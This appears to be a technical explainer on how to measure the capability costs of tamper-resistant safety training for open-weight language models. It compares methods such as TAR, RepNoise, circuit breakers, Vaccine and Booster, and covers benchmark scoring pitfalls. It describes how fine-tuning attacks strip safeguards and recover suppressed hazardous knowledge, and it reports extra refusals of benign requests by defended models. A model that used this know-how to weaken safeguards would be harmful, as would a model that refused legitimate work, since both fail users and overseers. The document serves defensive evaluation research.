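# How to measure the capability costs of tamper-resistant training that standard benchmarks miss

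## What tamper-resistant training is and how its cost is usually reported

The behaviour of a large language model depends on its weights, several billion numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it unsupervised and change it, and the developer cannot undo the changes.

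Tamper-resistant training is extra training before release, meant to keep a model's safeguards working after someone changes its weights. It may also make the model less useful for ordinary tasks. Researchers usually report this loss as the change in one average score, most often on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, and they often describe the change as small. However, a model can lose a lot of capability that such a score does not measure.

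### Why fine-tuning removes safeguards

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as legal contracts or customer e-mails. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where the model multiplies its input by a matrix W, LoRA uses W + BA instead, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 by 4,096 entries and B and A have rank 8, LoRA adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of the roughly 16.8 million adjusted in full fine-tuning. This reduction is why people outside large laboratories can fine-tune a model, whether for benign or harmful purposes.

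Fine-tuning easily undoes ordinary safety training because it changes the same weights that safety training relies on. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) describe how this happens in a single layer. Given an input x, the layer computes Wx before fine-tuning and (W + ΔW)x afterward, so its output drifts by ΔWx. They measured this drift on the prompts and safe answers from the model's safety training. Both the drift and the model's error on those answers grew with the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. They conjecture that the drifted activations no longer carry the information the model needs to respond safely. This is plausible, but the correlation doesn't prove it. Accuracy on the user's own task barely changed, so checking only that accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

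Fine-tuning on harmless data may be enough to weaken a model's safeguards, though the evidence is mixed. Huang and colleagues found that clean data did not effectively break the safeguard on the three datasets they tried. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that benign fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers with little loss of capability. They define tampering as any modification of a model's weights or internal activations that can undermine its safeguards. Fine-tuning is the most common form.

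### Two kinds of safeguard, and the problem of noise

Some safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests that it could answer, such as how to make a nerve agent. With others, developers try to suppress the knowledge itself, so that a user who gets past the refusal still gets nothing useful. To do this, they use two datasets, a forget set that represents what the model should lose and a retain set on which its behavior should not change.

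Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built both kinds with a method called TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if a safety score stays high after a broad range of strong attacks. They also point out that this definition is insufficient on its own, because a developer could meet it by overwriting the weights with random noise. The resulting model would be useless, but it would get only 25% of the answers right by chance on a four-option test of hazardous knowledge, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning would hardly change that. Every claim of resistance therefore also needs a measure of the capabilities the model has kept.

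The noise argument also applies to partial damage. Suppose the second number, the capability score, covers only half of what a model can do, and a defence ruins the other half. The defence would then look excellent on both numbers. How much a reported capability score proves therefore depends on what the test contains and how it is scored.

### What the usual tests contain

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The test set contains 14,079 of these questions, with at least 100 per subject. Each question has four options, labeled A to D. The evaluator takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, and the score is the percentage of correct answers.

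A model that had lost all its knowledge would still score 25% on average by guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 65% corresponds to knowing about 53% of the answers.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made a harder version, *MMLU-Pro*, because the best models had similar scores on the original MMLU. They removed 5,886 questions that more than four of eight fairly small models could answer, added new problems that need reasoning, and raised the number of options to as many as ten. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 fields, with 9.47 options on average, so guessing scores about 11%. The model writes out its reasoning first, and a program then searches the text for a phrase such as "answer is (C)". If the program finds none, Wang and colleagues pick an option at random. In TamperBench, an answer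 without a recognisable letter earns nothing, so a model that ignores the requested format can score below chance. A low score may therefore reflect lost knowledge, a weaker ability to follow instructions, or both.

GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by 1 point on MMLU but by 9 on the harder MMLU-Pro. This compares two different models, not one model before and after a defence, but it is a reason to doubt that a one-point difference on MMLU means an equally small difference in ability.

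*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a conversation test with 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. Each question has a follow-up. Another language model, GPT-4, marks each of the two replies out of ten, and the score is the mean of the 160 marks. The score has no chance level, and it depends on GPT-4's fallible judgment. GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the comparisons where both had a preference, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. It was much less reliable at marking mathematics. In a small trial, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases, which fell to 3 of 20 when it was given a reference solution.

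Fine-tuning can also raise a model's MT-Bench score substantially while barely changing its MMLU score. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on roughly 3,000 good conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU score rose from 35.2 to 37.3. They concluded that no single benchmark can determine a model's quality.

The fourth common test, WMDP, measures how well the safeguard works, so a low score is the goal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents four-option questions on biological, chemical and computer security (4,157 in one version of the paper, 3,668 by the count of Tamirisa and colleagues). To avoid publishing real weapons knowledge, the questions cover its precursors, closely related topics and components. A model that scores near 25%, the score expected from guessing, probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too.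 It may also lack legitimate expert knowledge, since the questions include topics like reverse genetics in virology. Li and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing knowledge inherently reduces what a model can do.

### Each method came with its own test of usefulness

Hossain and colleagues compared the tests used in the papers on four well-known defences and found no test of usefulness common to all four. They list MMLU for TAR and SST2, a task in which the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, for Vaccine. For circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the internal activations behind harmful answers (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*), they list the Open LLM suite, an average over several academic benchmarks. Two of the four papers also use MT-Bench, which the comparison omits.

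| Defence | Safeguard | Main evidence that the model stayed useful | How the authors put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues) | Suppressed knowledge | MMLU, without the subjects related to the suppressed one | "preserving benign capabilities" |
| TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues) | Refusal | MT-Bench | "benign capabilities are largely preserved" |
| Circuit breakers (Zou and colleagues) | Blocking of harmful answers | MT-Bench and the Open LLM average | "almost no penalty on standard capability" |
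| Vaccine (Huang and colleagues) | Refusal | Accuracy on tasks such as SST2 after fine-tuning on them | "negligible loss (up to 1.8%)" |

The similar phrases in the last column describe different things. An Open LLM average measures the model as released, while SST2 accuracy after fine-tuning measures how well the model does on one easy task once a user has trained it further. The SST2 result doesn't show whether the model performed well before fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues suggest that T-Vaccine, a successor to Vaccine that was also evaluated on fine-tuned tasks, may never have been designed to do well on benign tasks before fine-tuning. A paper's wording can also suggest a smaller cost than its data show. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in their own MMLU results, so the standard benchmark did detect a cost in that case, and they leave the full effect on capabilities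 to future work.

The same practice continues in research on unlearning, the wider field of removing knowledge from models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, reports preserved usefulness as average accuracy on MMLU.

TamperBench makes results comparable by settling on one test for everybody. It supports tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics, biology and coding, but the published experiments rely on a sample of 560 MMLU-Pro questions. Hossain and colleagues defend this choice by showing that when tampering cut the MMLU-Pro score by 10% or more, four of the other tests each also fell by at least 10% in 79 to 89% of cases. That is decent evidence that a big fall on MMLU-Pro signals general damage. It doesn't show whether another ability can collapse while the MMLU-Pro score holds steady, which is the case that matters for hidden costs. The four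 tests also exclude the biology test, which is the closest to suppressed knowledge of biological weapons.

### The losses that a single score can miss

A hidden cost is a loss of capability that the headline benchmark, the single average used to report a method's capability loss, shows as negligible or cannot detect. The loss is measured relative to the undefended model, which is the same model before the safeguard was added. Five kinds of loss are worth checking. The examples are illustrations, not findings, and some of these losses have so far been predicted more than measured.

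- Fine-tunability is how fast and how far a model improves when somebody trains it on a harmless task. A hospital might fine-tune a defended model to summarise discharge letters and find that it needs ten times as many examples as the undefended one. Training designed to obstruct harmful fine-tuning could plausibly obstruct the harmless sort as well.
- Near-domain knowledge is harmless knowledge close to the suppressed subject. WMDP includes questions on viral vectors, which researchers also use in gene therapy. A model that has lost the topic is of less use to a student of gene therapy.
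- Rare knowledge belongs to the long tail, the facts and kinds of input that seldom occur in training data or in benchmarks. The model may still describe diabetes correctly and get a metabolic disorder with a few hundred known patients wrong.
- Unfamiliar inputs are the rare kinds of input in that tail. A model might answer a question in clean English and fail on the same question in Welsh, or in a badly scanned form.
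- Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A defended model might answer as many questions correctly as before but attach 95% confidence to its mistakes.

An overall benchmark score can hide these losses even when the test contains the relevant questions, because the average dilutes them. Some MMLU subjects have only 100 of the 14,079 test questions. If a model fell from 75% to guessing in one of them, its overall score would drop by less than 0.4 points, which most readers would call noise. Breaking the existing results down by subject would reveal the loss without running anything new.

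Other losses won't show up in any breakdown of the scores, because the test cannot detect them. MMLU tests a model with fixed weights, so it doesn't measure how the model responds to further training. It scores only the most probable answer letter, so a correct answer held with 40% confidence counts as much as one held with 97%. Measuring confidence requires recording the probabilities separately. Hendrycks and colleagues did this for GPT-3 and found that its average confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, a gap that the MMLU score doesn't include. MMLU also can't detect losses involving facts or input formats that appear in none of its questions.

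Which of the two applies can depend on how the score is computed. MMLU includes near-domain biology, so a full table by subject could show damage there. However, Tamirisa and colleagues exclude subjects related to the suppressed domain when they measure benign capabilities. This is sensible because the safeguard is partly meant to reduce performance in those subjects. But a model could lose all its ordinary biology knowledge along with the dangerous part, and the score on the remaining subjects would not change.

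## Read the training objective to predict where losses will fall

A defended model could lose far more abilities than anyone has time to test. A quick way to narrow the search is to read the method's training objective, the formula that training minimizes. The formula adds up several terms, called losses, each of which measures one kind of error on one kind of data. Each training step computes the gradient, which is how the total would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the total. If lowering one term damages an ability that another term measures, the second term rises and its part of the gradient counteracts the damage, but nothing counteracts damage to an ability that no term measures.

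An ability that no term in the objective protects may not suffer, because the same weights serve many abilities and a term that protects one may also protect related ones. Reading the objective therefore gives only predictions, which still need to be tested.

### How TAR works, step by step

Tamirisa and colleagues train in two stages. The details here come from the version that suppresses biosecurity knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's open-weight model with 8 billion parameters.

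The first stage installs an ordinary safeguard called Random Mapping. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Random Mapping assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model until its hidden states on forget text point along these vectors, while also training it on retain text. This stage alone lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 27.3%, close to guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to 61.6% on average.

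The second stage makes the safeguard resistant. It repeats the following loop 750 times:

1. Copy the current weights and attack the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning.
2. Measure the tamper-resistance loss of the attacked copy on forget text that the simulated attacker did not see, at several points along the 64 steps.
3. Measure the retain loss of the original, unattacked weights on a batch of retain text.
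4. Combine the two gradients with weights of 4 and 1, update the original weights, and throw the attacked copy away.

The attack is the inner loop and the update in step 4 is the outer loop. Written as a formula, with θ for the model's weights, training minimises

λ_TR · L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

where the first term is an average over the simulated attacks, λ_TR is 4 and λ_retain is 1. For chemical security, Tamirisa and colleagues set λ_TR to 3.

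Step 4 uses the loss at the attacked weights to update the original weights. Tracing the exact connection between them through 64 steps of fine-tuning would take too much computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift. Suppose one weight is 1.00, the attack moves it to 1.30, and the tamper-resistance loss there rises by 2 per unit increase in the weight. With a learning rate of 0.01 and λ_TR = 4, plain gradient descent moves the original weight from 1.00 to 0.92. If the next attack shifts it by 0.30 again, it ends at 1.22, where the loss is lower.

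The retain loss has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_ref(x)‖²,

averaged over samples x of retain text. L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. The other part is the squared distance between the model's hidden states h_θ(x) and those of a reference model. It penalises changes inside the model even where the output stays the same.

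### Why TAR maximises entropy

An attacker who fine-tunes on hazardous text tries to lower the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next token. Tamirisa and colleagues tried the obvious defence of training the model to keep this loss high after an attack. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, however, so training can diverge. The model also learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply during the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly brought it back down.

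They maximise the entropy of the attacked model's predictions instead. Entropy, −Σ p log p over all possible next tokens, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. It has an upper limit, which the model reaches when all tokens are equally likely. Llama-3 chooses among 128,256 tokens, so its limit is log(128,256), or about 11.76. By the end of training with this loss, the simulated attacker made no progress at any point in the 64 steps.

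The effect also lasted longer than the attacks used in training. In one real attack of 1,000 steps, the entropy stayed close to its maximum for about 200 steps, and the cross-entropy never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.09% for the correct token. Beyond 500 steps, results varied with the order of the attacker's data. A defence has to generalise like this to be useful, but one that generalises to longer attacks may also affect harmless text that resembles the forget set.

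The choice of loss also affects confidence. A model can satisfy a cross-entropy penalty by being confidently wrong, because the penalty requires only a low probability for the correct token, but it can satisfy an entropy penalty only by being unsure. Any side effects on nearby subjects should therefore be misplaced confidence under a cross-entropy penalty and too little confidence under an entropy penalty.

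This reasoning applies only to the knowledge-suppressing version of TAR. For refusal, Tamirisa and colleagues use a loss that rewards the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. They set λ_TR = 0.1 and train for only 100 outer steps, then fine-tune the model for another 100 steps on ordinary instructions to improve its benign capabilities.

### What TAR's retain loss leaves free

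The retain loss covers only the text in the retain set. During the development of TAR, the instruction data in that set accidentally included a good deal of forget material, and users could still extract the suppressed knowledge from the released model with suitable prompts. The weakness disappeared after Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and trained again. The retain loss had apparently protected what was in its data, including material the developers wanted to remove.

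Losses should be larger on material that the retain data lack. The loop draws 750 batches of retain text. If each batch held 64 passages, training would use 48,000 of them, and a subject found in one passage out of 100,000 would have a 62% chance of never appearing. The batch size is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Training protects rare subjects and unusual kinds of input only to the extent that they share weights with common ones.

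Near-domain biology is at greater risk because part of it is in the forget set. Tamirisa and colleagues had another language model sort passages from a large public text collection into cellular biology and everything else. The 7,558 passages on cellular biology became forget data, and the other 42,426 became retain data. They added 54,258 forget passages from a public biology dataset and used the truly hazardous corpus only for testing. The tamper-resistance loss therefore acts directly on ordinary cell biology, so the model would become less useful to a student of the subject even if the method worked as intended.

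The loop computes the retain loss on the original weights and never on the attacked copy, so it constrains the model as released, but not after someone fine-tunes it. Yet some of the simulated attacks consist of harmless training. For chemical security and cybersecurity, two of the six simulated attackers fine-tune on retain data alone, in case this brings the hazardous knowledge back. In the biosecurity version, two attackers start with retain data and switch to forget data after about two thirds of the 64 steps on average. After every attack, the loop evaluates the attacked copy only on forget text, so a model that lost its capabilities under harmless fine-tuning would incur no penalty.

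Tamirisa and colleagues also report that where TAR kept the hazardous knowledge suppressed after an attack, the attacked model did badly on the retain questions too. They consider this acceptable because preserving those abilities is the attacker's responsibility. But they warn that ordinary users must keep forget-set material out of their own data or risk a poor model. Their one trial of benign fine-tuning, on economics, succeeded, so the gap in the objective doesn't always lead to damage.

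The paper is inconsistent about which model supplies h_ref. The equation uses the model after Random Mapping, while the printed algorithm uses the model before any safeguard. If the equation is right, the distance starts at zero even if Random Mapping has already damaged the model, and the penalty then keeps the model close to that damaged state. In the paper's ablation, a good part of the MMLU loss occurs during Random Mapping, the first stage, so anyone reproducing TAR should check which model the code uses.

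The objective has no term for confidence on text near the forget set. The language-modelling loss keeps probabilities sensible on retain text, and the entropy term pushes them towards uniform on forget text, but no term sets the boundary between the two. On a question about cell division, the probability of the right option might fall from 90% to 40% while the other three rise to 20% each. The MMLU score wouldn't change, because the right option would still be the most likely.

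TAR's entropy term should lower the probability of the right answer on ordinary cell biology, even for questions that the model still gets right. The probability should fall less in ecology, which the retain data may partly protect, and least in a remote subject such as law. If it falls equally in every subject, the entropy term is probably not the cause. The term acts on attacked weights, so the test should be run on the released model and again after a short benign fine-tuning.

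### Noise and rerouting: methods that change activations on harmful text

Representation noising, or RepNoise, doesn't use simulated attacks. In *Representation Noising* (2024), Rosati, Wehner and colleagues try to remove the information that an attacker would build on. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), this might help because earlier findings suggest that ordinary safety training relies on small, localised structures inside the model, which would make it easy to undo.

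The RepNoise objective is

L_stability + α · L_noise − β · L_ascent.

L_stability is the language-modelling loss on harmless text. L_noise measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise, so lowering it scrambles those activations. L_ascent is the language-modelling loss on harmful text, and the minus sign means training raises it. Training applies the last two terms at every layer and leaves out the tokens that a harmful example shares with its harmless counterpart, such as the question itself. The settings are α = 1 and β = 0.001, but the printed algorithm swaps the two symbols, so it isn't certain which term had the larger weight.

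Rosati and colleagues say a good defence should resist attack, keep the model's useful behaviour stable, generalise to unseen harmful data, and leave the model trainable, meaning about as easy to fine-tune as the undefended model. Their loss has terms only for resistance and stability, so training did nothing to secure trainability. They checked it afterwards, with good results on five text-generation tasks.

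The stability term also covers a narrow range of behavior. The main experiments trained on 10,000 harmful questions, each paired with a harmful answer and with a safe answer or refusal. The harmless half of the data therefore shows the model how to respond safely to harmful requests, and contains little of what people normally use a model for. The objective also has no equivalent of TAR's retain loss, which holds the activations on harmless text in place.

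The defence also depends on changing the model's earliest layers. When Rosati and colleagues froze those layers during the defence, the harmfulness score after a fairly weak attack was 0.73, compared with 0.08 when all layers could change. Harmless inputs pass through the early layers too, so these changes could plausibly have side effects.

The most specific prediction comes from an experiment that Rosati and colleagues offer as evidence of success. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a text was harmful. It was significantly less accurate on a RepNoise model than on the undefended one, although this RepNoise model came from an earlier run with different settings. Content moderation, a legitimate use, also requires recognising harmful text. A RepNoise model should therefore learn moderation more slowly than the undefended model, or end up less accurate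 at it, while learning an unrelated task such as sorting product reviews at the normal rate. Their trainability tests would not have shown this, because all five tasks involved turning structured data into text.

Representation rerouting, the technique behind the circuit breakers of Zou and colleagues, also works on activations, but with a different target. They designed it mainly against adversarial prompts, though they also tested it against attacks on activations. Training compares the activations of the original model and the new one on the same harmful text. The rerouting loss is the cosine of the angle between them, with negative values set to zero, so it disappears once the two are at right angles, whatever direction the new activations point in. The retain loss is the distance between the old and new activations on retain text.

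Over the 150 training steps, the weighting of the two losses shifts from nearly all rerouting to an equal split between rerouting and retention. Averaged over the run, rerouting gets three times the weight of retention. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama-3, additional refusals. When Zou and colleagues left out the refusals, the model became more robust and less capable.

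The objective sets no target direction, so it doesn't specify what the model does when a harmless request triggers the circuit breaker. The output can be gibberish as easily as a polite refusal. MMLU is unlikely to reveal such cases, because the circuit breaker may activate only after the model has started writing, as it did in one example from Zou and colleagues.

Zou and colleagues provide some evidence of false alarms. They counted refusals on 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate rose from 2.2% (11 requests) to 6.2% (31 requests), while its MMLU score went from 65.6 to 65.0. The comparison is slightly uneven because they searched both models' answers for refusal phrases but counted abnormal text as a refusal only for the defended model. Still, they measured a loss that the MMLU score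 doesn't reflect. Where the failures concentrate hasn't been tested. They should be most frequent in long answers to legitimate questions close to the harmful training data, such as how a pesticide poisons the nervous system, and they should often begin partway through the answer.

### Training against perturbations

Another group of methods disturbs the model during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. This group includes *Vaccine*, whose account of activation drift came up earlier, and latent adversarial training.

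In latent adversarial training, the disturbance represents an attacker who changes the model's activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the model into f, which turns the prompt x into activations, and g, which turns activations into an answer. Each training step searches for the change δ to the activations, of size at most ε, that does the most damage, then updates the weights so that g(f(x) + δ) still gives the desired answer. The training data pair each prompt with a harmless and a harmful completion, and a separate benign dataset serves as a retain set.

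The method trains the model to refuse at every point within a distance ε of a harmful prompt's activations. Some harmless prompts may also fall within that distance. For example, "How do I kill a Python process" has much in common with requests about killing people. Only the benign dataset can teach the model to answer such prompts, and only for the kinds of prompt it contains. The model should therefore refuse harmless prompts more often the closer their activations are to those of a harmful prompt, with a marked rise within ε. To test this, an evaluator would need matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, the distance between their activations in the undefended model, and the refusal rates of the defended and undefended models at each distance.

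Vaccine uses a similar perturbation for a different purpose. It imitates the drift that fine-tuning causes, so the model learns to keep giving its safe answers while its activations shift. The loss covers the safety-training data and has no term for general usefulness. That omission made some sense in the intended setting, a fine-tuning service where every customer trains the model further before using it.

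Training a model to ignore small shifts in its activations could also make it less sensitive to small differences that matter, such as the difference between a dose of 5 mg and a dose of 50 mg. If the insensitivity spreads beyond the safety data it was trained on, a Vaccine model should do worse than the undefended model on pairs of questions that differ in one decisive detail, such as a number or a "not", while its accuracy on unpaired questions barely changes. The gap should widen as the developer increases the perturbation. This prediction is more speculative than the one for latent adversarial training because the insensitivity may not spread that far.

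Booster, from the same group as Vaccine, perturbs the weights. During safety training it simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning and penalises the model for how much that step lowers the loss on harmful data. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, use a penalty of the same kind, alongside one on the curvature of the harmful loss, and show what it amounts to. For a small step of length ρ along the harmful gradient g, the loss falls by approximately

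L_H(θ) − L_H(θ − ρ · g/‖g‖) ≈ ρ‖g‖.

The penalty makes the harmful gradient small. If the gradient has length 5, a step of length ρ = 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.5. If training shrinks the gradient to 0.5, the same step lowers the loss by only about 0.05. The attacker therefore starts where the loss is nearly flat and makes slow progress.

Booster's penalty doesn't include the gradient of a benign task, but that gradient may overlap with the harmful one. Harmful training data typically consist of questions with detailed, compliant answers, and so do many legitimate datasets. A model that barely learns from the harmful data might therefore learn slowly from the legitimate data too. If so, how much Booster slows learning should depend on the task. An evaluator can test this by computing the cosine between the harmful gradient and each benign task's gradient in the undefended model. The higher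 the cosine, the more extra steps the Booster model should need to reach a given score. If Booster slowed all tasks equally, that would contradict this explanation.

### Self-degrading defences

The methods so far try to stop an attacker from gaining anything. With a self-degrading defence, harmful fine-tuning is supposed to ruin the model's general abilities, so that it complies with dangerous requests but is too incompetent to help. SDD (self-degraded defence) is one of the seven methods that Hossain and colleagues re-implemented for TamperBench. For such a defence to work, training has to make general ability depend on weights that harmful fine-tuning will change.

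The poor retain accuracy of attacked TAR models looks like the same effect, although Tamirisa and colleagues didn't set out to produce it. In both cases, the loss of ability is deliberate, or at least welcome, when the fine-tuning is harmful. But fine-tuning changes a model through gradients, whatever the purpose of the training. A hospital's microbiology reports may produce gradients much like those of a weapons manual, so fine-tuning on them could cause a similar loss.

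An objective can protect the model at release and ruin it after a harmful attack without determining what happens in between. One way to test this is to replace 0, 1, 5 and 10% of a benign dataset with harmless text close to the forget set, fine-tune the defended and undefended models on each version, and measure general ability afterwards. The undefended model's scores should hardly change, while those of a self-degrading model, or of TAR, should drop steeply at some fairly small share. The lower that share is, the more carefully users have to clean their data.

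### The predictions side by side

Everything in the right-hand column is a prediction. The WildChat result partly supports the entry for rerouting, and the limitation that Tamirisa and colleagues report partly supports the one for self-degrading defences. The first row applies to any of these methods that uses a retain set.

| Method | Property the objective leaves unprotected | Test and predicted result |
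|---|---|---|
| Any method with a retain set | Inputs that the retain data lack | Compare common and rare subjects or formats with the undefended model; rare ones lose more |
| TAR (suppressed knowledge) | Confidence near the forget set | Record the probability of the right answer in cell biology, ecology and law; it falls most in cell biology, even where the answer stays right |
| RepNoise | Harmless uses of information about harmful text | Fine-tune for content moderation and for an unrelated task; only moderation suffers |
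| Representation rerouting | Behaviour after a false alarm | Request long answers on legitimate topics close to the harmful data; some turn into refusals or gibberish partway through |
| Latent adversarial training | Harmless prompts whose activations resemble those of harmful ones | Plot refusals against distance from the nearest harmful prompt; they rise inside the training radius |
| Vaccine | Sensitivity to small but decisive differences | Use question pairs that differ in one number or negation; paired accuracy falls more than ordinary accuracy |
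| Booster | Learning speed on benign tasks that share gradients with harmful data | Count the steps to a fixed score; the delay grows with the overlap between gradients |
| Self-degrading defences | Benign fine-tuning on data that partly resemble the forget set | Mix in 0 to 10% of near-domain text; general ability drops steeply at a small share |

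## Rerun the headline benchmark against a fair baseline

Before testing for any of these predicted losses, an evaluator should check the loss the developers reported by running the defended and undefended models on the same questions, with the same prompts and grading program. Any other comparison mixes the effect of the defence with that of the test conditions.

### TAR's published cost

Tamirisa and colleagues made three models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, suppressing knowledge of biosecurity in one, chemical security in another and cybersecurity in the third. They tested each model, along with four unlearning methods not designed to resist fine-tuning, on the MMLU subjects unrelated to the suppressed one. The four methods were RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP; LLMU, which raises the model's error on the text to be forgotten; and two that Tamirisa and colleagues designed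 as simple baselines.

| Suppressed knowledge | Undefended model | Four methods without resistance | TAR | Points lost with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3 | 65.0 to 65.8 | 54.7 | 12.6 |
| Chemical security | 68.2 | 66.8 to 67.6 | 56.5 | 11.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 66.1 to 66.8 | 60.7 | 7.5 |

The methods without tamper resistance lost between 0.6 and 2.3 points, while TAR lost 10.6 on average. The standard test did detect the capability loss in this case, but the loss isn't apparent from the abstract alone.

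The undefended model is the right baseline for measuring TAR's total cost. RMU gives a rough estimate of how much of that cost comes from tamper resistance, because RMU also suppresses the knowledge but loses only 1.5 points in biosecurity. The estimate is rough because TAR doesn't start from RMU.

The refusal version of TAR lowered Llama-3's MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that benign capabilities were "largely preserved", since fairly capable open-weight models score lower. But the scores of other models don't measure how much capability Llama-3 lost.

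Their results table has a similar problem. It puts TAR's 6.3 next to 6.2 for RepNoise and 6.0 for R2D2, a defence against adversarial prompts, and the caption calls TAR's performance comparable. However, the RepNoise model started from Llama-2-7B and the R2D2 model from Zephyr-7B, and the table has no score for either starting model. The only other defence in the table that started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct is circuit breakers, which scored 8.0. On that model, circuit breakers lowered the score by 0.1 points and TAR lowered it by 1.8, although circuit breakers gave no protection against the fine-tuning attacks in that experiment.

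### Correct the score for guessing

Random guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, so a raw score makes a damaged model look better than it is. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted SOPHON, a defence for image classifiers and small image generators, to Llama-3, but never got a usable model despite extensive tuning. The biosecurity version still scored 27.2 on the retained MMLU subjects, which is 40% of the undefended model's 67.3.

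To correct for this, subtract the chance level from both scores before dividing:

share kept = (defended score − chance) / (undefended score − chance).

For SOPHON this gives 2.2/42.3, or about 5%, which is a fairer description of an unusable model. For TAR in biosecurity it gives

(54.7 − 25) / (67.3 − 25) = 29.7 / 42.3 ≈ 70%.

The TAR model therefore kept about 70% of its above-chance accuracy, whereas dividing the raw scores gives 81%. The chance-corrected figure is 73% for chemical security and 83% for cybersecurity. The four methods without tamper resistance kept 95 to 99%.

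How a paper expresses the loss also matters. TAR's average loss across the three models is 10.6 percentage points, which is 16% of the undefended score and 25% of the undefended model's above-chance accuracy. Tamirisa and colleagues write "10.6%", which a reader could easily mistake for a relative loss.

The correction assumes that every answer is either known or guessed at random. Models can often eliminate one or two options without being able to identify the right one, so the corrected score isn't a literal measurement of knowledge. It is still useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options.

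### An independent test on MMLU-Pro

Hossain and colleagues ran MMLU-Pro on five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct published by the defences' developers. They tested the models before any tampering, so the scores reflect only the effect of the defences. The TAR model scored about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The other four defences were circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, CRL (an extension of circuit breakers) and ReFAT (which simulates the removal of refusals during training). The models with these defences all scored at least 40%, so defended models evidently don't always score badly on this test.

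With guessing at about 11% on MMLU-Pro, the TAR model kept

(18 − 11) / (45 − 11) = 7 / 34 ≈ 21%

of its above-chance accuracy. This is far below the 70% it kept on MMLU. The scores come from 560 questions, but sampling error of a few points can't explain a fall of 27.

Hossain and colleagues identify this TAR model only as the one that TAR's developers released. It was probably a biosecurity version, because they compare its fall with the published biosecurity figures. But there are at least two released biosecurity versions, and it matters which one this was because the two perform very differently on some tests.

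Hossain and colleagues also trained defended models themselves, mostly with the default settings from the original papers. T-Vaccine and CTRL, which rewrites training data to make safe answers more predictable, lowered the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 38–46% to 7–9%. Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by 14 points with its default settings and by 8 after tuning.

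### Separate format errors from wrong answers

Part of the TAR model's low MMLU-Pro score came from answers that the grading program couldn't parse. Hossain and colleagues found that in 22% of its responses, the model wrote out the text of an option instead of giving a letter, although the prompt asked for a letter. The undefended model always gave one.

To see how much the answer format mattered, they had another language model regrade the responses, given the question and the options. The TAR model's score rose from 18% to 24%. The main text attributes 8 points of the fall to the answer format, but the regrading in the appendix supports only 6. Either way, wrong answers account for about 20 of the 27 points. By the regraded score, the TAR model kept 13 of 34 points of above-chance accuracy, or 38%.

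The results aren't evidence that the model knew more than it could express in the required format. If the regrading changed only the responses without a letter, the model did about equally badly with and without one. It was right in 6 of every 22 responses without a letter (27%) and 18 of every 78 with one (23%).

Format errors still matter, because a program that requires a letter will fail on a correct answer without one. But a user may be able to fix them with a better prompt or a more tolerant parser, neither of which would restore lost knowledge.

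The grading program was inaccurate for the TAR model, whose capability loss was in question. Across the other models and attacks that Hossain and colleagues checked, it agreed with the language-model grader 98.4% of the time, so they reasonably kept using the cheaper program. An evaluator should count the responses without a recognisable answer separately for the defended and undefended models, and read a sample of them.

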